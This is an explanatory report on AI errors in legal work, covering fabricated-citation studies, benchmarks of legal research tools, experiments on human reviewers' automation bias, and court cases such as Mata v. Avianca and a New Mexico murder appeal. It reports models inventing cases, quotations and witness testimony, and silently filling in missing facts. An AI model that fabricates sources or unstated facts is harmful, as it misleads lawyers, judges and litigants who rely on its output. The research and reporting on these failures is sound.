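Liu and colleagues also measured how often ChatGPT fabricates citations. They started with filings in which AI had invented citations and wrote 92 drafting prompts of the kind that could have produced them. One describes a woman who can't afford court fees and asks for an objection to a judge's recommendation, with relevant cases. The researchers gave the prompts to eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT, from late 2023 to late 2025. They looked up more than 8,000 case citations from the responses in CourtListener, a free database, and Westlaw,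 a commercial one.

About 25% of the citations from the early GPT-3.5 models were fabricated. The rate fell to 1.23% for a GPT-4o release from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. Comparing GPT-5.1 with the best of the earlier models is a little unfair, because the lowest of several measurements is usually low partly by chance. But the difference had a p-value of 0.001, so chance is unlikely to explain all of it. The experiment covers only one developer's models, ends in 2025, and counts only fabricated citations, not the other three types of error.

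Even the low rates matter in a document with many citations. If each model answered each prompt once, the average document had about eleven. Suppose each citation has the same independent chance of being fabricated. The chance that a document contains at least one is then

1 − (1 − 0.0123)¹¹ ≈ 13%

at the 2024 rate, and about 53% at GPT-5.1's rate. The true figures are probably lower, because fabricated citations are likely to cluster in the same documents.

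Checking citations can become harder even when the rate of invented citations falls. The newer models put more citations in each document and cited less famous cases. Other courts had cited the typical case in GPT-3.5's drafts more than 500 times, compared with 105 times for the typical case in one GPT-4o model's drafts. A lawyer may recognise a landmark case but has to look up an obscure one, which a free database may not have.

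### Research tools that search first

A model in a legal research product can copy a real citation from the text the product retrieves instead of composing one from memory. This removes the main cause of invented cases, but the search may return a case that addresses only a related point, or the model may misread the right one.

A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) said that the AI tools from Westlaw and its main competitor, LexisNexis, can cite real cases that don't support their answers. For example, when asked whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence, a tool might answer that the courts are split and cite a case, but the lawyer who reads it finds no support for that answer.

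The best-known early measurements come from two overlapping teams. Dahl and colleagues (2024) asked chatbots about federal court cases. Lou and Shin (2026) report in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* that the share of hallucinated answers ranged from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2. Magesh and colleagues (2025) tested commercial research tools, which hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. Some later papers describe that 17% to 33% range as a rate of fabricated citations, but it also includes wrong answers and real sources that don't support the claim. The range therefore isn't comparable to GPT-5.1's 6.57%, which is the share of citations that were fabricated.

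*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) asked models 250 legal questions, with follow-ups, and required them to cite a source for each factual claim. Another model then looked for the sources and checked whether they supported the claims. For GPT-5.2 with reasoning, 33.5% of claims failed the check without web search and 35.6% with it. For Claude Opus 4.5, search lowered the rate from 44.8% to 33.0%. These figures are rough because the checking model agreed with human annotators about a source's content only 88% of the time, and that comparison used scientific rather than legal questions.

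*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested the survey tools of the two big legal databases, Westlaw and Lexis, on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance. Westlaw's tool answered 58% correctly and Lexis's 64%. Answering yes every time would have scored 50%. Westlaw's tool wrongly answered, for example, that Alaska can deduct food-stamp debts from unemployment benefits, and cited unrelated sections of the law.

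The researchers' own tool, STARA, scored 83%, which rose to 92% when they counted valid laws missing from the government's answer key. They didn't make this correction for the commercial tools, so it isn't fair to compare 92% with 58%. Westlaw's tool also accepted only 300 characters, so they had to shorten the background to each question. Still, neither commercial tool did well enough for a lawyer to skip reading the statutes.

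The most recent results are better. *NitiBench+*, published in November 2026, tested 33 models on Thai law, including some released this year. The best almost never invented a legal provision, even from memory. With a search tool, all 13 proprietary models had rates at or near zero. The models that still invented many provisions seldom used the tool. Qwen3-8B, for example, made up 19% of the sections it cited. These results don't contradict the much higher rates from Fan and colleagues, which include claims that a real source fails to support. *NitiBench+* counts only sections that don't exist, and Thai statutes are an easier subject than American case law because they have a fixed list of numbered sections.

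### Using models to check citations

Liu and colleagues tested whether one model can catch citations invented by another. They took 1,000 excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed before 2022 and added errors of the five types to half of them. They also used 300 model-written summaries of real cases, most of which were wrong. They tested the checkers on 390 of these 1,300 texts.

Two measures describe how well a checker does. Recall is the share of the errors that it finds. Precision is the share of its warnings that are right. The F1 score combines them:

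F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A checker can reach perfect recall by flagging everything, but its precision and F1 score will then be poor. GPT-5, with access to CourtListener and web search, had a recall of 84.4% and a precision of 40.8%, which gives

2 × 0.408 × 0.844 / (0.408 + 0.844) ≈ 55.0%

GPT-5's precision was 41%, so about six in ten of the warnings a court clerk received would be false alarms. If the excerpts contained 100 errors, GPT-5 would find 84 of them and raise roughly 120 false alarms. Without search, its recall was only 58.2%.

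GPT-5's warnings would probably be right less often on real briefs, because about a quarter of the citations in the dataset contained an error and real briefs probably have a smaller share. If one citation in fifteen were wrong and GPT-5 flagged correct citations at the same rate as in the dataset, only about one warning in eight would be right.

A newer system, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code running the Opus 4.8 model, had the opposite weakness, with a precision of 76.1% but a recall of 62.8%. Its F1 score of 68.8% is the best in the study, but a clerk who relied on it would miss more than a third of the errors. Which system is better depends on whether the clerk has time to sort through false alarms.

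GPT-5 found all the non-existent and mismatched citations, 95% of the misquotations and 83% of the misrepresentations, but only 53% of the wrong page numbers. Liu and colleagues created the non-existent citations with names of law reports that don't exist, which made them easier to detect than a model's inventions, which often use the names of real reports. GPT-5 scored poorly on page numbers because free databases often lack the official ones.

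Gaps in the free databases also cause false alarms. The test texts contained 132 correct citations that CourtListener could not find. GPT-5 flagged 25% of them as errors, and Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66%. But some apparent false alarms were real mistakes. The checker found more than ten typing errors that the people who wrote the briefs had missed.

Missing records can also distort research. Ovcharov (2026), in *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle*, checked the same 400 answers about Ukrainian law against two versions of a database built from court decisions. With the smaller version, 15% to 21% of the citations appeared to be invented. With a much larger version, only 0.1% to 1.1% did, and the ranking of the four models changed. A separate register of legislation confirmed that checks against the smaller version had flagged real provisions as invented. Researchers who publish a rate of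 invented citations therefore need to state which database they used and how complete it was. Liu and colleagues' drafting experiment is fairly safe from this problem because they also searched Westlaw.

Checking a citation is easier when the model has the right court opinion. Demir and Canbaz (*When Citations Mislead?*, 2026) gave seven models full opinions from New York's highest court and 3,396 short claims about them. Gemini 3 Flash correctly classified 97% of the claims as supported, contradicted or not found in the opinion, though the researchers had also used it to help build the test. Across all seven models, 4% of contradicted claims were misclassified as supported, compared with 15% of claims that the opinion didn't address.

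Models sometimes filled gaps in an opinion from their own knowledge. One opinion referred to a traffic offence only by its section number, and most of the models accepted a claim that described the offence in words. The description was legally accurate but did not appear in the opinion, so accepting the claim counted as an error. A lawyer might not mind that mistake, but a model that relies on its own knowledge instead of the opinion can also approve a citation to a case that never addressed the point.

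### Declining to cite anything

Checkers would have less work if models declined to cite a case when they had no suitable one. In October 2026, Demir tested this with 5,314 passages from American court opinions. Each passage cites a case, and the model must choose the holding (the legal conclusion) for which the court cited it. In 1,670 passages, Demir replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case, so the correct choice was a sixth option, "none of these".

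The six language models still chose a holding in 38% to 86% of those passages. Gemini 3.8 Flash did best at 38%, while GPT-6 Luna chose one in 67% and Claude Haiku 5.5 in 81%. Demir ran these small, cheap models with little or no reasoning, so the leading models may do better. Demir also tested "decision models", a new kind that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious, Jev, chose a wrong holding in only 30% of those passages, but it also declined to answer 26% of the questions that had a right answer. The language models declined to answer less than 8% of those questions.

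How cautious a model should be depends on what each mistake costs. Suppose a wrong citation costs a lawyer k times as much as an unnecessary check, and the model's answer has a probability p of being right. Citing without a check is worthwhile only if k(1 − p) < 1, or

p > 1 − 1/k

The model should be more than 80% sure if a wrong citation is five times as harmful, and more than 90% sure if it is ten times as harmful. Demir knows of no estimate of k for legal research, and it must vary a great deal between a first draft and a brief about to go to court.

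Requiring two models to agree can reduce wrong answers. Gemini 3.8 Flash alone chose a wrong holding on 18.4% of all items. When Demir accepted its answer only if a decision model agreed, that fell to 9.4%, but the share of items sent to a person even though the right holding was available rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. That seems a worthwhile tradeoff for a law firm, which has somebody to do the checking.

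People without a lawyer are in a worse position. Lou and Shin point out that they often leave out facts because they don't know which ones matter. In one study they cite, models given incomplete requests filled in the missing details without saying so 41% of the time. A person who can't tell which facts are missing is also unlikely to notice that the model has made some up.

### A real rule for the wrong case

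Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should judge each important legal claim by whether the cited authority warrants it, and stop treating invented cases as the main problem. The authority must exist, support the claim, apply to the facts and jurisdiction, and still be in force. It must also have the legal weight that the answer gives it, so an answer can't present a dissenting judge's view as binding law.

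In their main example, somebody has lost a federal case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether the deadline to appeal is 30 days. A model says yes and cites the federal rule that sets a 30-day limit. The citation passes a check for existence and relevance, but the next paragraph of the same rule allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party. Someone who read the answer on day 40 might give up an appeal that was still possible.

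A warranted answer would give the 60-day limit and explain why it applies. If the question didn't name the opponent, the model should ask who it was. Refusing to discuss deadlines would avoid the error but wouldn't help the person, and Taranukhin and Shwartz count that as a failure too.

Their standard is closer to what a client or judge needs than a count of invented cases. But their pilot consisted of 18 answers that they wrote themselves, so it shows how the scoring would work, not how often models fail. Scoring real answers would also require people with legal training to check each claim against the law in force at the relevant place and date. That takes far more work than looking up whether a case exists, which helps explain why most published rates still measure whether cited cases exist.

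## Experiments on whether human reviewers catch the errors

A person usually has to check whether an authority supports a claim, and the developers' rules for hiring and legal work also depend on a person reviewing the model's recommendations. That review protects applicants and litigants only if reviewers notice when a recommendation is wrong.

### Correct advice, wrong advice and no advice

A reviewer who accepts every recommendation may have a good tool or may be showing automation bias. To tell which, researchers can have the same people decide some cases with correct advice, some with wrong advice and some with none, rotating the cases so that each appears in all three conditions. The gain in accuracy over the unaided cases when the advice is correct measures useful reliance, and the loss when it is wrong measures automation bias. Without the unaided cases, researchers would blame the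 tool for mistakes people would have made anyway.

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) used hidden instructions to make a chatbot give right or wrong answers to puzzles that tempt people into a quick mistake. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

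The three experiments had 1,372 participants, who chose to consult the chatbot on more than half of the trials. In the first experiment, access to the chatbot raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when the chatbot was right and lowered accuracy by 15 points when it was wrong. Using the chatbot also made people more confident, even when it had misled them.

If those effects stayed the same regardless of how often the chatbot was wrong, the chatbot would improve average accuracy whenever it was right more than 15/(25 + 15) = 37.5% of the time. A chatbot that was right 95% of the time would add 0.95 × 25 − 0.05 × 15 = 23 points. An employer could therefore get better decisions overall even if staff rarely catch the chatbot's mistakes.

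Across all three experiments, participants accepted faulty answers 73.2% of the time and overruled them 19.7% of the time, according to Orland's *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*. The 15-point loss is smaller than these figures might suggest, partly because some participants would have got the puzzle wrong without help.

### Screening candidates with biased recommendations

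*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people correct a biased hiring tool. The researchers recruited American adults online to screen candidates for 16 jobs, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper, and had usable data from 528 of them. For each job, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. The researchers matched four of the candidates for quality, two of them White and two Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was plainly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any trial in which a participant chose him. In every remaining trial, the participant therefore picked two candidates from one group and one from the other.

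Participants first chose candidates without advice, then screened three more sets with simulated AI recommendations that were balanced, moderately biased or severely biased. The moderate bias matched the strength of the preferences the researchers had measured in three real language models. The table covers 1,526 decisions.

| Recommendations | High-status jobs: advice favoured White candidates | High-status jobs: people did | Low-status jobs: advice favoured White candidates | Low-status jobs: people did |
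|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderately pro-White | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Severely pro-White | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| Moderately against White | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Severely against White | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

People's choices did not differ significantly from the advice when it was moderately biased, and they resisted severely biased advice slightly. Without advice, 49% of choices for high-status jobs favoured White candidates, so severely pro-White advice changed about 41 of the remaining 51 choices in every hundred.

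The four main candidates were about equally good, so using the advice as a tie-breaker was not a mistake in any single case. The experiment shows that human reviewers can adopt almost all of a tool's bias, but it doesn't show that they would reject a clearly better candidate because a tool advised it. Most participants also had little or no experience of hiring. Caliskan, the senior researcher, said in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) that real hiring data is almost impossible to get.

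Before screening, some participants took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status. Employers use similar tests in bias training. The test shifted some choices against the usual stereotypes by about 13%. The effect varied with the status of the job, but none of the pairwise comparisons was significant, and Wilson and colleagues did not find that the test made people less likely to follow the AI. Doubting the AI's advice also offered limited protection. When the advice severely favoured candidates of other races, people who rated it as poor were still 44.6% less likely to favour White candidates for high-status jobs.

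An experiment with professionals found much less deference. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, recruited 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose one applicant from each of twelve pairs, either without AI support or with support from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done in an arithmetic task or a lending game.

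Even when an applicant's AI grade was two points higher, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following either AI. But the generic AI still moved them from slightly favouring women, as they had without AI, to discriminating against them. They followed the generic AI as often as the fair one, even though the researchers had told them the generic one might lead them to discriminate.

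Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. The two experiments are compatible, because Wilson's participants had little else to distinguish the candidates, while these professionals could compare age, education, income and interview scores. The AI in Gaudeul's experiment was a small statistical program that displayed grades, so the result may not hold for a language model that generates arguments for its choice.

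### Law students with AI assistance

*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024), an early trial, found that GPT-4 made law students much faster but improved their legal analysis only slightly and inconsistently. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026, first circulated in 2025) tested newer tools and found larger gains in quality. In that trial, 127 law students were given six assignments, such as a client email, a legal memo and a contract. Each student did two without AI, two with OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview and two with Vincent AI, a research product that retrieves legal sources.

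Law professors graded the work from 1 to 7 on accuracy, analysis, organisation, clarity and professionalism. LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) reports that quality rose in four of the six assignments, by about 10% to 28% with o1-preview and 8% to 15% with Vincent. Quality did not improve on the one contract task. Students also finished five of the six assignments faster, by 12% to 28% with o1-preview and 14% to 37% with Vincent.

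The published version reports significant gains of 50% to 130% in "productivity", or quality divided by minutes. The higher figures exceed what the separate results for quality and time imply. Even o1-preview's largest gain in quality, combined with its largest saving in time, would raise quality per minute by only about 78% (1.28/0.72 − 1). The higher figures may come from averaging each student's ratio, which would give a few very fast finishers a lot of weight. The students also reported their own times.

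The evidence on accuracy was mixed. The finished work contained 11 hallucinations when students used o1-preview. It contained 3 when they used Vincent, about as many as without AI. If every student completed every assignment, each tool was used for 254 pieces of work, so at most about 4% of those written with o1-preview contained a hallucination. These counts include only hallucinations that remained after the students reviewed their own work. Because the trial did not plant errors, it can't show what share the students caught.

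### Judges with AI assistance

The largest experiment with judges took place in Pakistan. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, randomly divided 1,559 trial judges into three groups. One group got JudgeGPT, an assistant that draws on Pakistani case law and statutes, with training in how to use it. Another got JudgeGPT with a general course on technology and law, and the control group got only the general course.

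Districts with more judges in the first group resolved more cases. At the median level of exposure, the increase was 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3% of the average. Appeals fell slightly. The tool-specific training also led judges to use the tool more for summarising and improving text and less for open legal questions, whose answers are harder to verify.

Fewer appeals are only weak evidence that the rulings stayed accurate, because a litigant may lack the money to appeal or may not notice the mistake. Mehmood and colleagues also had GPT-5-mini compare judgments the same judge wrote before and after the training. The model picked the later one 59% of the time, according to Telkom University's *Pakistani Judges Give Their Verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026). Two experienced lawyers checked 90 of these comparisons and agreed with the model 70.6% of the time, nearly as often as they agreed with each other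 (73%). But a judgment can be better written and still rest on a wrong answer from the assistant. No published trial appears to have given sitting judges deliberately wrong advice from a language model, so their rate of automation bias is unknown.

Earlier research on judges and machines mostly concerns statistical risk scores, which some American courts use to help decide whether to release a defendant before trial. A guideline converts the score into a recommended decision, which the judge doesn't have to follow. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) mathematically models experiments on such recommendations. In the model, the chance that a judge follows a recommendation depends on both the judge and the design of the experiment. For example, people try to stay consistent with their earlier decisions, so a judge who sees scores in some cases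 may decide the others differently.

Those results may not carry over to language models. A judge given a risk score still has to write the reasons, but a language model supplies reasons that a busy judge can adopt. Fluent text may also be more persuasive. In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Seabrooke and colleagues (2024) found that lay people who didn't know the source were more willing to act on a model's legal advice than on a lawyer's.

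On the other hand, a judge can check the claims in written reasons, which is not possible with a single risk score. How much this helps depends on the type of error. Some public defenders interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* found misleading summaries and interpretations harder to detect than obvious citation errors.

### When review adds errors

Suppose a model gets 50 of 1,000 cases wrong and reviewers catch 30% of the errors. They correct 15 and leave 35. If they also wrongly overrule 2% of the 950 correct recommendations, they add 19 errors, which brings the total to 54, four more than with no reviewers.

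For N cases, an error rate e, a catch rate c and a rate f of wrongly overruling correct advice, the total is

errors = N × [e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f]

All the numbers in this table are illustrative.

| Share of errors caught | Share of correct advice overruled | Model errors left | Errors reviewers add | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | – | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 30% | 0% | 35 | 0 | 35 |
| 30% | 1% | 35 | 9.5 | 44.5 |
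| 30% | 2% | 35 | 19 | 54 |
| 60% | 2% | 20 | 19 | 39 |

If a model gets 50 of 1,000 recommendations wrong and reviewers catch 30% of those errors, review reduces the total number of errors only if reviewers overrule fewer than 15 of the 950 correct recommendations, or about 1.6%. This is harder with a more accurate model, because there are fewer errors to fix and more correct recommendations to overrule. The total also counts every error equally. A court might accept many needless checks to avoid one wrong ruling, as long as the checks end in the right decision.

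### Deciding first, warnings and required reasons

One proposed remedy is to have reviewers decide before they see the advice. A trial at the University of Minnesota tested something similar. Bednar, Cleveland, Erbsen and Schwarcz had about 100 law students summarise legal materials, write a memo applying them to a client's problem, and then revise the memo. Half used Gemini 2.5 Pro for the summaries, nobody used AI to write the memo, and everybody used it for the revision. Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* (2026) reports that students who used AI at the start produced summaries 50% to 70% better. They also did better on the memo, which they wrote without AI.

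When students revised their drafts with AI, weaker drafts often improved, but some of the stronger ones got worse. Schwarcz suggested in the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* that tired students with about 20 minutes left had deferred too much to the model. Chance could explain part of the pattern, because an unusually good draft tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. No group revised without AI for comparison. Still, writing a careful answer first did not reliably keep students from accepting worse wording.

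Deciding before seeing the AI's advice also preserves the reviewer's own bias. The professionals in Gaudeul's study stated their preferences first, and then overrode the fair AI partly to suit those preferences. The method is also slow, since a recruiter who must judge all 400 applicants for the payroll job unaided gains little from a screening tool. Judging only a random sample without the scores would take less time, and would show the employer how often the tool changes the recruiter's mind.

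Warnings have not worked well so far. In Gaudeul's experiment, professionals followed the generic AI no less than the fair one despite a warning about discrimination, though there was no unwarned group using the generic AI for comparison. Scientific American reported in May 2026 that teaching users about AI's limitations has had limited results. Experience with errors may work better. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) surveyed 380 Indian law students. Those who had come across fabricated citations several times rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for those who had never come across one. But this may be because students who check more find more fabrications.

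A warning can also make reviewers more suspicious without making them better at spotting errors. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) found this pattern in an experiment on AI reviewers. Models checked whether documents were current using a record that had gaps, and they missed problems the record left out. When three of the models were warned that the record was incomplete, they caught most of these problems again, but their false alarms also returned. If a warning led human reviewers to catch 50% of errors instead of 30%, but also to wrongly overrule 3% of correct advice instead of 1%, total errors in the example would rise from 44.5 to 53.5.

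The evidence for rewards and feedback is stronger. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, with 450 people, half got 20 cents for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. The share of faulty advice that participants rejected rose from 20% to 42%, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. But this feedback is hard to reproduce at work, because most recruiters never learn how a rejected applicant would have done. An employer could approximate it by planting a few applications with known scoring errors and telling recruiters which ones they missed.

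None of these human experiments tested whether making reviewers write reasons for accepting a recommendation helps them catch errors. Wilson and colleagues cite mixed evidence on a different remedy, showing reviewers the reasons for the machine's recommendation. The professionals in Gaudeul's experiment could see how much gender and nationality had contributed to each grade, but they did not follow the generic AI any less than the fair one.

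The closest test of requiring judges to give reasons used language models in their place. *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026) planted an error in a lawyer's material, and the models adopted it in only 2.9% of 3,832 rulings, though they may have recalled the real case instead of checking the record. When the prompt stated a duty to check, the share of rulings that openly corrected the error rose from 9% to 25%, but the models adopted the error just as often. Open corrections still have some value because the parties learn what was wrong.

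### Adding a second reviewer

A second reviewer can reduce or increase the total number of errors, depending on how disagreements between the reviewers are settled. Suppose each reviewer catches 30% of the model's errors and wrongly overrules 2% of its correct advice, and that their mistakes are independent. One reviewer alone would leave a total of 54 errors. If either of two reviewers can overrule the model, 24.5 of the 50 original errors remain but the reviewers add about 37.6, for a total of about 62. If both must agree, 45.5 remain and the reviewers add about 0.4, for a total of about 46. These numbers are again illustrative, and two reviewers who tend to make the same mistakes would gain less from either rule.

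A third option is to send disagreements to someone who has time to check them properly. Demir's test with two models worked this way and halved the number of wrong citations. The second model was of a different kind and much cheaper, so Demir could afford to ask it about every answer. Some models tend to get hard items wrong when others get them right, so disagreement is a useful signal of where a lawyer should look first. But when both models make the same mistake, they both approve the wrong citation, and the lawyer still has to read the case to find it.

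## The court record of filings and rulings with AI errors

*Mata v. Avianca* was the first widely known case in which lawyers filed citations that a chatbot had invented. The lawyers represented the plaintiff in a personal-injury lawsuit against the airline Avianca. When Avianca asked a federal court in New York to dismiss the lawsuit, they used ChatGPT to research their reply, which cited at least six decisions that didn't exist and included made-up quotations from them. When the other side and the judge questioned these cases, the lawyers stood by them and submitted supposed copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written.

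On 22 June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* records that Castel punished them both for failing to check the original filing and for standing by the fake opinions afterwards.

Castel attached one of the fake opinions, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, to his ruling as an example. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that Westlaw and Lexis then added the fake opinion's full text to their databases, with links that sometimes led to other fake cases. Both companies replaced the text with an image within days. By June 2026, only one other court had cited *Varghese*, in a ruling that disciplined a lawyer for AI errors.

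### What Charlotin's database counts

In April 2025, Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, began collecting court cases in which filings or rulings contained AI errors. His database had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

The most detailed breakdown is six weeks older and comes from Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data and downloaded the database on 12 October, when the total was 2,184 cases. The United States accounted for 1,492 of them (68%). People representing themselves were responsible for 885 of the American cases (59%) and lawyers for 587 (39%). Charlotin told Robert that his coverage of the United States is especially strong because court information is easier to get there, so the 68% doesn't show that American lawyers and litigants make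 more mistakes.

In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate list, which includes suspected and disputed cases. It reached 100 entries in October 2026 (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). By his provisional count, 64% involved people without a lawyer and 18% involved lawyers. Employment tribunals accounted for 24%, more than any other court or tribunal.

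Charlotin's database covers cases in which a court finds or implies that someone relied on material invented by AI, and discusses this in more than a passing remark. An opponent's accusation is not normally enough, though Charlotin includes some rulings in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. He finds cases through tips, targeted searches and automated extraction. Many entries record only a warning, so the total is not a count of punishments.

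The database can't give an error rate, because many errors never reach it. An error is included only if somebody notices the false citation, the court writes about it, and Charlotin finds the ruling. If the parties settle first or the judge ignores the citation, the court may never write about the error.

The number of AI-assisted filings is also unknown. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* divided the roughly 40 million American cases filed since January 2023 by the 955 or so cases then in the database, and got one documented error per 41,000 cases. Clio, which sells software to law firms, acknowledges that this figure leaves out errors nobody caught. The 40 million also include cases that involved no AI. If AI had been used in one case in ten, the documented rate among those cases would be ten times as high.

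In Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* (2026), researchers tried to estimate how many filings AI had helped to write. Depending on its settings, an AI detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same complaints from Santa Clara County, California. The researchers then calibrated their detectors, using filings from Charlotin's database as examples of AI text and filings from before ChatGPT as examples of human text. The calibrated detectors found signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the 2026 complaints examined, compared with almost none in 2022. The true share could be higher, because a careful lawyer's AI-assisted draft may not look much like a filing full of invented cases.

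### A fall in 2026

Robert reports that the number of cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools.

Some of this decline may disappear as Charlotin finds more cases. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put his database's total at 712 at the end of 2025. The November total includes about 940 cases from before 2026, so he must have added roughly 230 older cases since then, an increase of about a third. A similar increase in the third-quarter count could erase the decline.

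The kind of error may also be changing. Demir notes that 933 of the 2,203 matters in the database in October involved a real authority cited for something it doesn't support. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes a federal appeals court as saying in February that the problem now often involves false quotations or statements of law. Those errors are harder to spot than a case that doesn't exist, so the fall in rulings could be partly because courts are catching a smaller share of the errors.

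### Invented witnesses in a murder appeal

In New Mexico, a lawyer used ChatGPT in the appeal of a man serving life in prison for murder. The lawyer gave it a computer-generated transcript and other case materials, expecting what he called "a bulletproof summary". The brief he filed contained testimony from witnesses who didn't exist, apparently including a description of the gunman's clothes.

On 9 September 2026 the state's Supreme Court fined the lawyer $5,000, held him in contempt and said it would refer him to a disciplinary board. The justices found he had shown little remorse or concern for his client. He said he was remorseful and hadn't understood how far AI could invent facts, according to *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

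A public defender took over the appeal on 2 September, and it was still pending when the court imposed the fine. Nobody yet knows whether the false brief will affect the result, but the prisoner had to change lawyers mid-appeal because of a mistake he didn't make. Somebody had to compare the brief with the transcript to find the invented material, since it concerned the facts of the trial and a citation checker would not have caught it.

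### Fabrications in judges' own orders

In June 2025 a group of teachers, professors, students, parents and organisations challenged a Mississippi law restricting diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools and colleges. Federal judge Henry Wingate temporarily blocked the law on 20 July. His order named 11 plaintiffs who were not parties to the case and attributed to the law four phrases that don't appear in it. It also cited declarations from four people who don't appear in the record. An appeals court later wrote that these people might not be real.

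Two days later, the state told the court about these mistakes. According to *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026), Wingate then removed the order from the docket, replaced it with a corrected version that carried the original date, and refused to restore the first one. He called the errors clerical. The corrected version still cited a case that doesn't exist, even though the news site Mississippi Today questioned the citation that same month.

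After Senator Chuck Grassley asked whether AI had played a part, Wingate replied in an October 2025 letter that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity "strictly as a foundational drafting assistant" to gather public information from the docket. He said the clerk had entered no confidential material. According to FedScoop, he also said the order was an early draft that had skipped his chambers' usual reviews, which include citation checks.

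Wingate had meanwhile issued a preliminary injunction, a longer-lasting block on the law. On 22 October 2026 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, cancelled it and ordered that another judge take over the case. Its opinion relied on Wingate's explanation of what caused the errors. It also said that the district court "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent" had ignored and manipulated the governing law (Arrington, 2026, *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*). The remark was a jibe, and the court did not find that AI caused the legal mistakes. Wingate had admitted to AI use only in the July order, and the appeals court also criticised how he had read Supreme Court precedent. The third judge on the panel agreed with the result but did not join the criticism.

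Mississippi can now enforce the law against its challengers while the case continues. The fabrications may not be the only reason, because the appeals court disagreed so strongly with Wingate's reading of the law that it might have cancelled the injunction anyway. The court did not decide whether the law is constitutional.

Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, withdrew a 2025 decision in a securities lawsuit because it contained quotations that didn't exist. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Called Out for Nonfactual Rulings Admit to Use of AI* (2025) reports that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research. According to PYMNTS, Neals said the intern did so without approval, and he blamed "human error" for the release of the draft. Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings* notes that Neals again refused to dismiss the lawsuit in his corrected opinion, so the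 errors don't seem to have changed the result.

The judges say both rulings were released before anyone had completed the usual review, which would mean neither release was a case of automation bias. The corrected Mississippi order is more worrying because it still cited a nonexistent case, even though the state had already listed errors in the first version and the court had good reason to check the rest.

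### Which lawyers courts catch

In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* (2025), Pfefferkorn analysed 114 American cases from Charlotin's database in which courts or opponents had linked errors in a lawyer's filing to AI. The cases involved 129 law firms and government offices, of which half were solo practices and another 40% were firms of 2 to 25 lawyers. The lawyers represented plaintiffs in 56% of the cases and defendants in 31%.

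These figures don't show that small firms are more careless. Pfefferkorn had no count of how many filings each kind of firm makes, and firms of this size dominate the American legal profession. A large firm may also have staff who check citations, or may find and correct an error before the judge writes about it. But a lawyer working alone has less help checking filings, so the risk of an error could well be higher.

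Only 34 of the 114 cases identified the tool. ChatGPT appeared in 18, AI products from Westlaw in six and Claude in five. The pattern was similar in Vaquill's larger count from October 2026. Of 117 American lawyer cases that named a tool, about 57 involved ChatGPT or another GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 involved products sold to lawyers.

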